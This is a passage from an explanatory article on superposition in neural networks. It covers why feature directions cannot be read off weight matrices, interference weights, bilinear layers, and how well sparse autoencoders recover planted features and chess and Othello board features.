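A dictionary can have many more useful entries than the layer has features. Suppose a model stores a compass bearing as a point on a circle in two dimensions. A dictionary with 360 directions, one for each degree, could rebuild any point from a single entry with an error of less than 1% of the vector's length, and one with 3,600 would be even more accurate. Each entry would have a clear meaning, such as "heading due east", but the model stores only one bearing, which two coordinates describe completely. Shi and colleagues cite studies that found curved and multidimensional representations in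 language models, though nobody knows how common they are.

The number of entries could also underestimate the number of features. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the unexplained variance may include features they missed. Some entries counted as dead may represent things that occur less than once in 10 million tokens. Dictionaries can also split one feature among several entries and learn different entries when researchers train them again. An entry count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of features.

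### Rotated features and other explanations

A layer with no more features than neurons could also produce much of the evidence from individual neurons. Its feature directions could be perpendicular to each other but not line up with the neurons, as in the rotated two-neuron layer described earlier. A probe would then need several neurons to detect any one property, and the "social security" neurons could be an example of this. Only a count showing more features than dimensions could rule out this explanation.

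Gurnee and colleagues also discuss the possibility that a probe needs several neurons because the property itself has several parts. A model might detect athletes with one neuron for each sport, or recognise a living female soccer player from separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". The athlete case is easy to identify because only one of the neurons fires for each athlete, but the soccer player case is harder to tell apart from superposition because all three neurons fire together. The "social security" neurons also respond to many unrelated phrases, which makes this explanation less likely for them.

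Chance in the initial weights can also make neurons polysemantic, as the toy experiments showed. Some apparent features may not be features. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the inputs that most strongly activated a random direction shared a theme about as often as the inputs that most strongly activated a trained neuron. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a direction. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much rotation, chance and a shortage of dimensions each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

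### A forecasting model with little sign of superposition

The clearest negative result comes from PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as electricity use, traffic and the weather instead of processing language. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) found that a version with one layer and 32 to 256 neurons performed roughly as well as the published three-layer version on most of the standard datasets.

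Yıldırım trained dictionaries on the activations of this layer's neurons, with between half and four times as many entries as neurons, and replaced the activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions. On average, the forecast errors with the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214%, although the smallest should have lost important information if the forecasts relied on many more features than neurons. Making each of the ten most active entries five times stronger moved the forecasts by about 0.03 standard deviations on average.

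The larger dictionaries rebuilt the activations more accurately, and on most datasets nearly all of their entries were active. The layer may therefore contain detail that the forecasts do not need. Yıldırım examined only one place in a small model and does not claim that superposition was absent.

This result suggests that a transformer can perform well without relying on superposition, but it does not count against superposition in language models. Simple linear models also do well on these forecasting tasks, which suggests that the tasks need few features, and the theory predicts no superposition when there are enough dimensions for all the features.

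### Counting recoverable features per dimension

A direct measurement would count the features that a readout can recover and divide by the width. Shi and colleagues define this quantity as the packing degree:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{m}\,\max |F|,$$

where $F$ is any set of features that meets the two conditions for superposition, interference and recoverability, with a readout of a chosen type. For the layer $h = f_1 - f_2$, with rare features and a strict tolerance, $\kappa$ is 2 with a ReLU readout and 0 with a linear one. A value above 1 would mean that the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions. The studies of word pairs, output layers and dictionaries do not measure it.

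The residual stream of the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 dimensions, so it would have to hold at least 1,601 features to have more features than dimensions. Labelling a large body of text for several thousand properties and training a probe for each would not alone establish this, because recoverable properties can outnumber stored features. If a layer stores only the latitude and longitude of a city, it stores two features, but a nonlinear readout can recover whether the city lies north of 40 degrees, north of 41 degrees, within 100 kilometres of Denver, and so on. A valid count would therefore also have to show that each property contributes its own direction to the activation vector.

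Bereska and colleagues used a simpler measure in 2025, which Shi and colleagues describe. They took the entries of a learned dictionary, calculated each entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and defined the effective number of features as

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

For 100 equally active entries, this measure gives 100 effective features. Dividing by the number of neurons gives effective features per neuron. This ratio still depends on the dictionary, because splitting every entry into two equally active ones would double the ratio without changing the model.

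Comparing different model designs would be an indirect test. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each input. Such a model can give a rare feature its own neurons without much extra computation, because those neurons use little when they are not running. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

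## Why the weights do not give a list of features

Researchers have to estimate how many features a language model has because they cannot look up the feature directions in its weights. They can do so in the first toy network of Elhage and colleagues, where each input is one feature and the corresponding column of the weight matrix is that feature's direction. A layer inside a language model instead takes in another layer's activation vector, and each column of its weight matrix corresponds to one coordinate of that vector. If the features already overlap in that vector, no column corresponds to a single feature.

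Still, the file determines the model's output for every possible input, so it is reasonable to hope that a better way of reading it would reveal the features.

### One neuron at a time

The simplest way to list the features is to read each neuron's incoming weights. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, this works until features are so rarely active that neurons start to share them. For example, in networks with ten features and five ReLU neurons, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons when features were active less than 4% of the time. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron takes part in four features.

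Reading this network neuron by neuron would therefore give five mixtures of four features each. Elhage and colleagues could see the pairs because they had labelled the inputs. Even with the labels, they had no very simple explanation for the code by which three neurons shared features in a network trained on somewhat more frequent features.

Individual weights mean even less in the residual stream, because we can rotate its coordinates without changing the model's behaviour. Only quantities that the rotation leaves unchanged, such as the inner product of two directions, can carry information about the network. Elhage and colleagues conclude that we can usually make sense of weights only when they connect things we already understand. Early researchers could trace circuits in vision models because the neurons at both ends of a weight each had a single meaning.

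### Factorising a weight matrix

Singular value decomposition does not depend on the choice of coordinates. It splits any matrix into a sum of parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a strength called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. If a layer's features were perpendicular and the layer multiplied each by a different strength, the decomposition would find them exactly.

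When a model uses superposition to hold more features than dimensions, the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix cannot list them all. A matrix that reads from the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream has at most 1,600 components, however many features the stream holds. The decomposition also makes the components' directions perpendicular to each other, which the features' directions are not.

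It may not find even one of them. Consider a linear layer that reads five features from a plane and writes each one back along its own direction. Feature $i$ contributes $w_i w_i^\top$ to the weight matrix, so the file contains only the sum of these contributions, which is the second-moment matrix of the directions. If the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, or six directions point to the corners of a hexagon, the sums are

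$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i w_i^\top = \frac{5}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i w_i^\top = 3\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix stretches the plane equally in every direction, so its two singular values are equal and any two perpendicular axes can serve as its singular vectors. Turning the pentagon by ten degrees would not change its matrix. The factors $5/2$ and $3$ determine the number of features only if every direction is known to have length 1. A pentagon whose directions have length $\sqrt{1.2}$, about 1.1, produces the same matrix as the hexagon.

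The same problem arises beyond regular polygons. Shi and colleagues note that a set of $n$ directions of length 1 meets the total-overlap bound exactly when its second-moment matrix is $n/m$ times the identity. The decomposition therefore reveals least about the arrangements with the least total interference. The covariance of the activations doesn't help either, because it is proportional to the same matrix when the features are independent and have equal variance.

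Another approach is to find one feature somehow, remove its direction from the space, and look for the next. Elhage and colleagues point out that this works only without superposition. Removing one direction of the pentagon reduces the plane to a line. The other four features then lie at about $0.95$, $0.59$, $-0.59$ and $-0.95$ on that line, so their four distinct directions have become two opposite ones.

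When features differ in strength or frequency, the singular values differ too, and the leading singular vectors tend to point toward strong features. A singular vector can then be meaningful, but the full set still cannot list every feature.

### Searching the space of directions

Testing candidate directions one by one, without a formula, is not feasible either, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2's stream, the directions within 60 degrees of a given candidate make up at most a fraction $(\sin 60^\circ)^{1600}$ of all directions. An angle of 60 degrees is not very close, yet we would need at least about $10^{100}$ candidates to have one within that angle of every possible direction.

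Each candidate direction would also need a test of whether it is a feature. Checking whether the inputs that activate it most share a theme is a poor test, because random directions pass about as often as trained neurons do.

A search that improves its candidates step by step could take far less computation, but it needs a score to improve. The usual score is how well a few directions at a time can rebuild activation vectors, which come from running the model on inputs.

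### Which features occur together

Knowing the correct directions is not enough to tell whether the features are recoverable. The ReLU readout of the layer $h = f_1 - f_2$ is almost perfect when each feature is present 1% of the time, but its $R^2$ is zero when each is present half the time. The weights are 1 and $-1$ in both cases. The cases differ in how often the two features occur together, which the weights file does not record.

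The weights may hold indirect evidence of the features, because they are a product of the training data. In the toy networks, features that rarely occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, and rare features came with negative biases. But we cannot simply work backwards from the angle between two features to how often they occur together. Two perpendicular directions may belong to features that often occur together, or to unrelated features in a layer with dimensions to spare. Measuring the angle also requires knowing the features' directions, which are what we are trying to find.

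### Virtual weights

If some other method has found all the feature directions, the weights might be readable as connections between those features. If a neuron takes input from a layer through the weights $v$, the virtual weight from feature $i$ to that neuron is $\langle v, w_i\rangle$, the amount by which the neuron's sum rises when the feature's value rises by 1. To find the virtual weight between two features in different layers, one multiplies all the matrices on the path between them.

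Take the three features at 120 degrees, and a neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ that reads along the first. Its virtual weights are

$$1, \quad -\tfrac12, \quad -\tfrac12.$$

They might mean that the neuron should copy the first feature, and that the two negative entries are interference. They might also mean that the second and third features are supposed to inhibit the neuron. To decide, we need an input on which it matters, such as one where the first two features both have the value 1:

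| Task of the neuron | Correct output | Actual output | Output with the second entry set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first feature | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First feature minus half of each other one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The weights are identical in both rows, but removing the second entry corrects the output in the first row and makes it wrong in the second. If no two features ever occur together, the entry doesn't affect the output in either task. After a ReLU, the neuron outputs the first feature when only that feature is present and zero otherwise, which is correct for both tasks.

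Training could not have produced the cleaner weights 1, 0, 0 in this layer. The three directions add up to zero, so the virtual weights of any neuron that reads the plane also add up to zero. A neuron stores two numbers, which determine all three virtual weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this "weight superposition" and uses "interference weights" for the unwanted part of the virtual weights.

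### Matching toy weights to a language model

Olah and colleagues at Anthropic define interference in two ways. The first compares each virtual weight with the ideal weight it would have if features did not need to share dimensions. The second measures how the loss changes when the virtual weight is removed, and the weight counts as real if the loss rises.

They started with a toy network that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions. Its 2,000 stored weights give 10,000 virtual weights. Because the network's task is to copy, they knew which virtual weights should be there. They then compared plots of these weights with plots from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues that extracted features from a one-layer language model. The virtual weights in that study connect features to output tokens.

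A histogram of the toy weights resembled the one for a feature that responds to Hebrew text. The researchers then retrained the toy network from a different random start and plotted each virtual weight against its counterpart from the first run. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The language model had shown a similar pattern.

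Interference weights are not always small. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the weights to tokens that fit base64 overlapped in size with the weights to tokens that don't, so no size cutoff separates the two groups. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy network, which computes a random set of connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions.

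The match is only suggestive. It rests on plots that look alike. In the language model, the researchers sorted tokens by whether they fitted the interpretation of a feature, but did not measure any effect on the loss. They stopped training the first toy network early because the resemblance was closer that way, and they found no version of the second that kept the overlap when fully trained. They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

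Their exact tests also take too much computation for large models. Ten million features have $10^{14}$ ordered pairs, and each pair would need its own measurement. They tried four substitutes that need less computation, but only one, the size of the weight, can be measured without running the model on inputs. The other three depend on how often, or how strongly, a connection acts during those runs.

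### Interference in a trained transformer

In a follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the loss directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They then replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse substitute trained to reproduce the MLP's output, and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

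The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows the token "IN". On the direct path from input to output, however, the largest virtual weight from "IN" leads to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly chosen dictionary of features cannot explain the large weight.

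Helpful and harmful weights turned up at every size. The largest weights were sensible and useful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for one that responds to the ends of French words, they connected it to tokens in Arabic script. A third feature fires on line breaks in computer code, though its weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. It gets its main input through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and strong negative weights from other kinds of white space keep it from firing on those. Someone who read only the largest positive weights would have concluded that the feature depends on position in the text.

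Turner and colleagues made more progress by ranking weights by their effect on the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of about 3.33 at the end of training. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the ranking.

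The remaining list was still long. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped on average. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is almost three times as many numbers as the original model has. They suspect that a better set of features would give a sparser description. The model was tiny, and its loss was still falling when training ended, so the proportions may differ in a large model, but the "utions" example does not depend on them.

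### Labelled rows and readable singular vectors

Some parts of a model can be read directly. The clearest case is the embedding table, which has one row for each token. The model's vocabulary identifies the token for each row, but it doesn't list the properties that the model computes along the way, such as "is in French".

One can use the table to read other weights by checking which tokens' directions a weight vector most resembles. Millidge and Black (2022), in a post from the AI company Conjecture, report that most neurons still look like mixtures when read this way, but that singular vectors were much easier to interpret. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors gave lists of tokens with an obvious theme, such as politics or online business. The same procedure found no themes in random matrices.

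This is compatible with the argument about factorisation. The person labelling a direction counted it as readable if they judged that roughly three quarters of its top tokens fitted one theme. The first singular vector usually just picked out common words. Most directions in the first five or so layers were unreadable, as were those beyond about the hundredth, and some were plainly mixtures. Readability fell among later directions when Millidge and Black did the labelling but not when GPT-3 did, and they could not explain the difference. The method is also limited to one perpendicular set of directions per matrix. It can name at most two themes per direction, since opposite ends sometimes had different meanings, such as fire and ice.

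So training does leave traces of meaningful directions in the weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* offers a likely reason. Where a trained matrix's singular values differ from those of a random matrix, its singular vectors overlap considerably with the directions along which the model's activations vary most. Building on this, later papers use singular directions to study what models compute. *Beyond Components* uses them to separate different computations within one attention head or MLP, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes them as an alternative to dictionaries that require training. Singular directions may well be a good way to find some of a model's features quickly.

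### Bilinear layers

A different design makes the weights easier to analyse. The nonlinear function in an ordinary neuron makes it hard to follow how inputs combine. A neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums together instead. As Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show, the layer's output along any chosen direction then has the form

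$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i \langle q_i, x\rangle^2,$$

where $x$ is the input and one computes the matrix $Q$ from the weights alone. The directions $q_i$ are its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give their strengths. The formula is exact for every input, including those that nobody has tried.

In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues per digit mattered, and the leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits. In one test, a network had to classify images as resembling either a hidden target image or its negative. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target. Pearce and colleagues solved this puzzle without the training images or the hint that earlier researchers had needed, but they had to train a new network with a bilinear layer because their method does not work on the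 original one.

The eigenvectors need not be features, however. Suppose the layer multiplies two features with perpendicular directions. The decomposition is

$$x_1 x_2 = \frac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \frac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2,$$

so the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two features, with eigenvalues $1/2$ and $-1/2$. Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output made positive words more likely when a negation such as "not" met an expectation of a negative word. It had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, $-0.66$. The two eigenvectors describe the computation well, but one still needs the features "negation" and "negative word" to say what it does.

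Those features, and the output direction, came from sparse autoencoders, which need data. In a single-layer network, the method can use the directions of the final answers as its output directions, but inside a deeper model it has to get them from somewhere else. The eigenvectors for a given output are also perpendicular, so again there can be at most $m$ of them.

Bilinear layers performed almost as well as the usual kinds in the experiments, so a developer could choose them without losing much, but they do not help with existing models.

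### Querying a network of known form

The last exception is a theorem that allows more features than dimensions. Allen Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers a function of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\big(\langle v_i, x\rangle\big),$$

in which every feature has a direction $v_i$ and its own response $\sigma_i$. The researcher knows this form but none of the directions or responses. They may choose any input $x$ and observe the output, with a small error. Liu proves that an algorithm can recover the directions, up to sign, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and dimensions. No two directions may be too close together, and no response may change too steeply.

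The responses must also be nonlinear. If every response simply multiplied by some number $a_i$, the whole sum would be

$$\sum_i a_i \langle v_i, x\rangle = \Big\langle \sum_i a_i v_i,\; x\Big\rangle,$$

and the function would depend on one combined vector. The separate directions would be gone, much as the pentagon disappeared into a multiple of the identity.

When the responses are nonlinear, the feature directions can be found from the function's Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. A term that varies only along $v_i$ consists of waves that travel along $v_i$, so the transform of the whole sum lies on $n$ lines through the origin, one for each feature. The algorithm measures how much of the transform lies in a large region and subdivides only the regions that are not empty, which avoids an infeasible search through all directions.

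Anyone who has the weights can answer the queries by running the network, so this method needs no text and no knowledge of which features occur together. It relies instead on the assumption about the form, which a deep language model doesn't satisfy because it isn't a single sum of this kind. One hidden layer of ReLU neurons does satisfy it, but there the theorem would return the neurons' input directions, which the file already contains. If those neurons are polysemantic, the recovered directions are also mixtures of features. The theorem does prove that having more features than dimensions doesn't by itself make the features impossible to identify.

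### What the weights determine

A network's weights determine the function it computes, but not a list of its features. To get that list, a researcher also needs either inputs, which show which features occur together and which connections matter, or an assumption that replaces them, such as labels for the rows of a table or a known form for the function.

A researcher can have a language model generate text and then run the model on that text, so the inputs don't have to come from outside the model. But the researcher is then studying activations, not working from the weights alone.

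### Three routes from 2022

Elhage and colleagues saw three possible ways around the problem. One is to train models that have no superposition. Penalising the total size of the activations achieved this in their toy networks, but it raised the loss. They expected a large drop in performance in language models, which seem to gain a lot from storing rare features in superposition. More recent work has approached this goal by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero. Turner and colleagues describe results by Gao and colleagues, who found that such models are easier to interpret but less capable. They also describe a replication by Drori, in which the small circuits that researchers extracted were sometimes unfaithful to what the model computes.

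Another approach is to search a trained model's activations for a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. This leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot harm performance. But nobody knows how many directions to look for, and Elhage and colleagues expected the scale to be a serious engineering problem, because the search would involve activations from millions of neurons on billions of tokens and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer. The dictionary would also describe the network only indirectly, since its directions are not the parts the network is built from.

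The remaining option is to combine the two by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then looking for its dictionary. A small reduction should barely raise the loss, because training presumably stops near the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, and the loss hardly changes close to a minimum. It is less clear how much easier this would make the search. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried training toy networks to resist adversarial attacks. This reduced superposition, but to remove it completely they had to train against attacks 80% as large as the input.

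## Learning features from activations, tested where the answer is known

The most widely used of these approaches is now to search a trained model's activations for a dictionary. Activations contain information that the weights lack. In the pentagon example, turning the five feature directions by ten degrees left the weight matrix unchanged. But if only one feature is active at a time, the activation vectors lie on five rays from the origin, and those rays turn with the features. The share of vectors on each ray shows how often that feature occurs, and any vectors between two rays show that the two features sometimes occur together.

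Nobody can see such rays in a layer with thousands of dimensions and many active features per input, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find them.

### One pass through a sparse autoencoder

The researcher first runs the model on a large collection of inputs and saves the activation vectors from one layer. The model itself does not change. The SAE is a separate, much simpler network that takes each saved vector $h$ and tries to rebuild it from a few dictionary entries. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard form:

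$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, z + b_d.$$

The encoder, with weights $W_e$ and biases $b_e$, turns the $m$ numbers in $h$ into a longer list $z$, with one number for each latent. Dictionaries often have 8 to 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its direction, a column of $W_d$ with length 1, then adds up the results and the vector $b_d$, which is the same for every input.

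For example, a layer with two dimensions might have a dictionary of three directions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. For the activation vector $h = (0.5, 0.2)$, the encoder takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction, which gives $0.5$, $0.2$ and $-0.2$. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so $z = (0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The decoder then computes $0.5\,(1,0) + 0.2\,(0,1) = (0.5, 0.2)$, which is exactly $h$.

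Accurate reconstruction alone would be too easy a goal. An SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions can rebuild every vector perfectly by giving each neuron one latent for positive values and another for negative ones, which reveals nothing about the features. Training therefore also has to keep most latents at zero. One way is to add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents:

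$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\Big].$$

The decoder directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions very long. The penalty uses the sum instead of the number of active latents because that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly.

Training with the L1 penalty also makes active latents smaller than they should be. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact reconstruction above has a loss of $0.07$, all of it from the penalty. Lowering both active latents by $0.05$ adds a squared error of $0.005$ but cuts the penalty to $0.06$, so the total loss falls to $0.065$.

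A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents at full size and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathrm{TopK}(a)_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only the first latent in the example and outputs $(0.5, 0)$, with a squared error of $0.04$. The researcher chooses $k$, and every input gets $k$ latents however many features it contains. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so $k$ is only the average number per input. The JumpReLU variant sets a latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold.

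In all these versions, the encoder makes one linear measurement per latent and then discards the small results. This makes it less powerful than the sparse-optimisation methods that can recover features when the directions are known. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this kind of encoder may be too weak to find the sparse solution even when the dictionary is correct.

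### Exact reconstruction from the wrong features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the true feature values were $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$. The last two features point in opposite directions, so most of their contributions cancelled, leaving the vector $(0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE had the correct dictionary and rebuilt this vector exactly, yet it missed one active feature and gave the strongest a lower value than the first. No other readout could have done better from that vector alone, because the true values and the SAE's values both produce it.

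The dictionary can also be wrong while the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose four features point along $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, only one is active at a time, and the learned directions are these four rotated by 45 degrees. When the first feature has the value 1, the latents along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ each take the value $0.71$, and their contributions add up to $(1, 0)$. The other three features are reconstructed the same way, so the error is zero on every input, although none of the learned directions is a feature direction.

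An L1 penalty favours the correct dictionary in this case, because the penalty for each active feature is $1.41$ with the turned dictionary and $1$ with the correct one. But which dictionary has the lowest penalty depends on which features occur together. Suppose $(1,0)$ represents "is in French" and $(0,1)$ represents "mentions a dog". The penalty for a French text about a dog is then $2$ with the correct directions, and $1.41$ with a single latent along the diagonal. If the dictionary has a spare latent and such texts are common, the penalty is lowest when that latent represents "French text about a dog", even if the model has no such feature.

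Cui and colleagues looked for conditions under which an SAE must find the true feature directions. They studied a simplified SAE with the same weights in the encoder and decoder, no biases and no L1 penalty. They proved that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error if there are at least as many latents as features, no two feature directions have a positive overlap, and features are so rare that almost no input contains more than one. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $2m$ directions without positive overlaps, so the theorem covers at most two features per dimension.

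They also state that the solution is unique if the number of latents equals the number of features. With a plain ReLU, the four features above are an exception, because they satisfy all the conditions but the turned dictionary also has zero error. Keeping only the largest latent would rule out that dictionary.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow separate encoder and decoder weights. They too assume that features rarely occur together, so the loss is approximately a sum of the errors on each feature alone. This sum is zero exactly when

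$$w_i = W_d\,\sigma(W_e w_i) \quad \text{for every feature } i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, TopK or a similar function. The condition only says that the SAE rebuilds each feature direction. If there are more latents than features, the equations have many solutions, and some contain no true feature direction at all. Tang and colleagues give an example with four known directions, in which an SAE reached almost zero error with a dictionary that matched none of them.

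Training can also stall at a poor solution. Suppose one latent responds to two perpendicular features and rebuilds both as the point halfway between them, while a second latent never fires. Tang and colleagues show that no small change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone reduces the error. They prove that such solutions exist for many groupings of features. This helps explain why researchers often restart latents that have stopped firing.

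More encouragingly, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that sparse coding can recover individual features if few are active at once and no small group of feature directions is linearly dependent (a "spark" condition). *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one modified training method recovers every feature if the activations follow a particular statistical model. But nobody can check these conditions directly in a language model, because its true features are unknown.

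### Planted features

Researchers can test an SAE on activation vectors they generate from directions they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each vector by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active per input to match the data.

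Three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. These were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which rebuilds each vector at several levels of detail. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

A score of 0.67 is less impressive than it sounds, because a large dictionary offers many directions to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector overlaps with it by about a third, so subtracting the overlap removes about a ninth of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves roughly a tenth of the squared length. This search could therefore explain around 90% of the variance even with a completely random dictionary.

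The test is also demanding. By the earlier formula for basis pursuit, reading 20 active features out of 3,200 would take about 200 dimensions even if all the directions were known. TopK found the directions anyway, since training uses many activation vectors and doesn't need to decode every one correctly. The data must therefore have contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three failed because of how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

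In a more realistic version, the features differed in frequency, from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The most frequent 8% of features produced about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features.

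Tang and colleagues ran a similar test with far less crowding, and the results were quite different for BatchTopK:

| | Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 100 | 768 |
| Active features per input | about 20 | about 20 | about 10 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 3,200 | 16,000 |
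| Recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 84.9% |
| Recovered by BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 84.8% |
| Recovered by JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0% |

In the last column, a feature counts as recovered if it has a similarity of at least 0.95 with one of the encoder's directions, rather than the decoder's. An SAE with a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty also recovered 0% by this measure. Its best matches had an average similarity of 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions, so a looser threshold would not have helped. Tang and colleagues improved most of the scores slightly by fixing some latents to known feature directions during training. For TopK, recovery of the remaining features rose to 87.6%.

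A feature's strength, like its frequency, affects how easily an SAE learns it. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built each activation from one strong and one weaker feature. Their SAEs easily learned a precise latent for every strong feature, but learned precise latents for the weaker ones less easily. The difference disappeared when the researchers accepted less precise latents.

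### Chess and Othello

Random directions may be unlike the features of a trained network. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used transformers trained on the written moves of chess and Othello games. The chess model was trained only on text such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but it made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. Researchers therefore have a list of properties that the model represents, such as "there is a knight on f3". The chess list has 768 properties, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares.

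Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on a layer with 512 dimensions. For each property, they found the latent that detected it best and calculated that latent's F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the property's occurrences on which the latent fires. Coverage is the average of these best scores. In a separate test, they tried to reconstruct the board from all the latents with at least 95% precision, counting a piece as present if any latent for it fired.

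| Best result | Chess coverage | Chess board | Othello coverage | Othello board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A latent that was never wrong but fired on only a third of a property's occurrences would score about 0.48, so a coverage of 0.48 does not mean that the SAE found 48% of the properties. The board scores suggest that such partial detection was common, because the latents together located most pieces even though single latents detected them poorly. Some latents fired for a piece only when it was part of a common configuration.

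The comparison favours the probes, since researchers train a separate probe for each property on labelled examples and train an SAE without labels. The list of properties also reflects how people describe a board. The model might represent a castled king and its pawns as one feature, and a latent for the whole group would then be correct but score badly. Still, the probes show that the activations contain the position of almost every piece, and the SAE latents did not fully capture that information.

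Reconstruction and sparsity, the usual measures, did not show some of these differences. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents did no better on either measure than those with 4,096, but they had better coverage and board scores.

Results from board-game models may not carry over to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that an Othello model activates far more dictionary entries at once than language models do. In some late layers, the number of active entries was close to the model's width of 128.

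### Why a general latent goes silent on special cases

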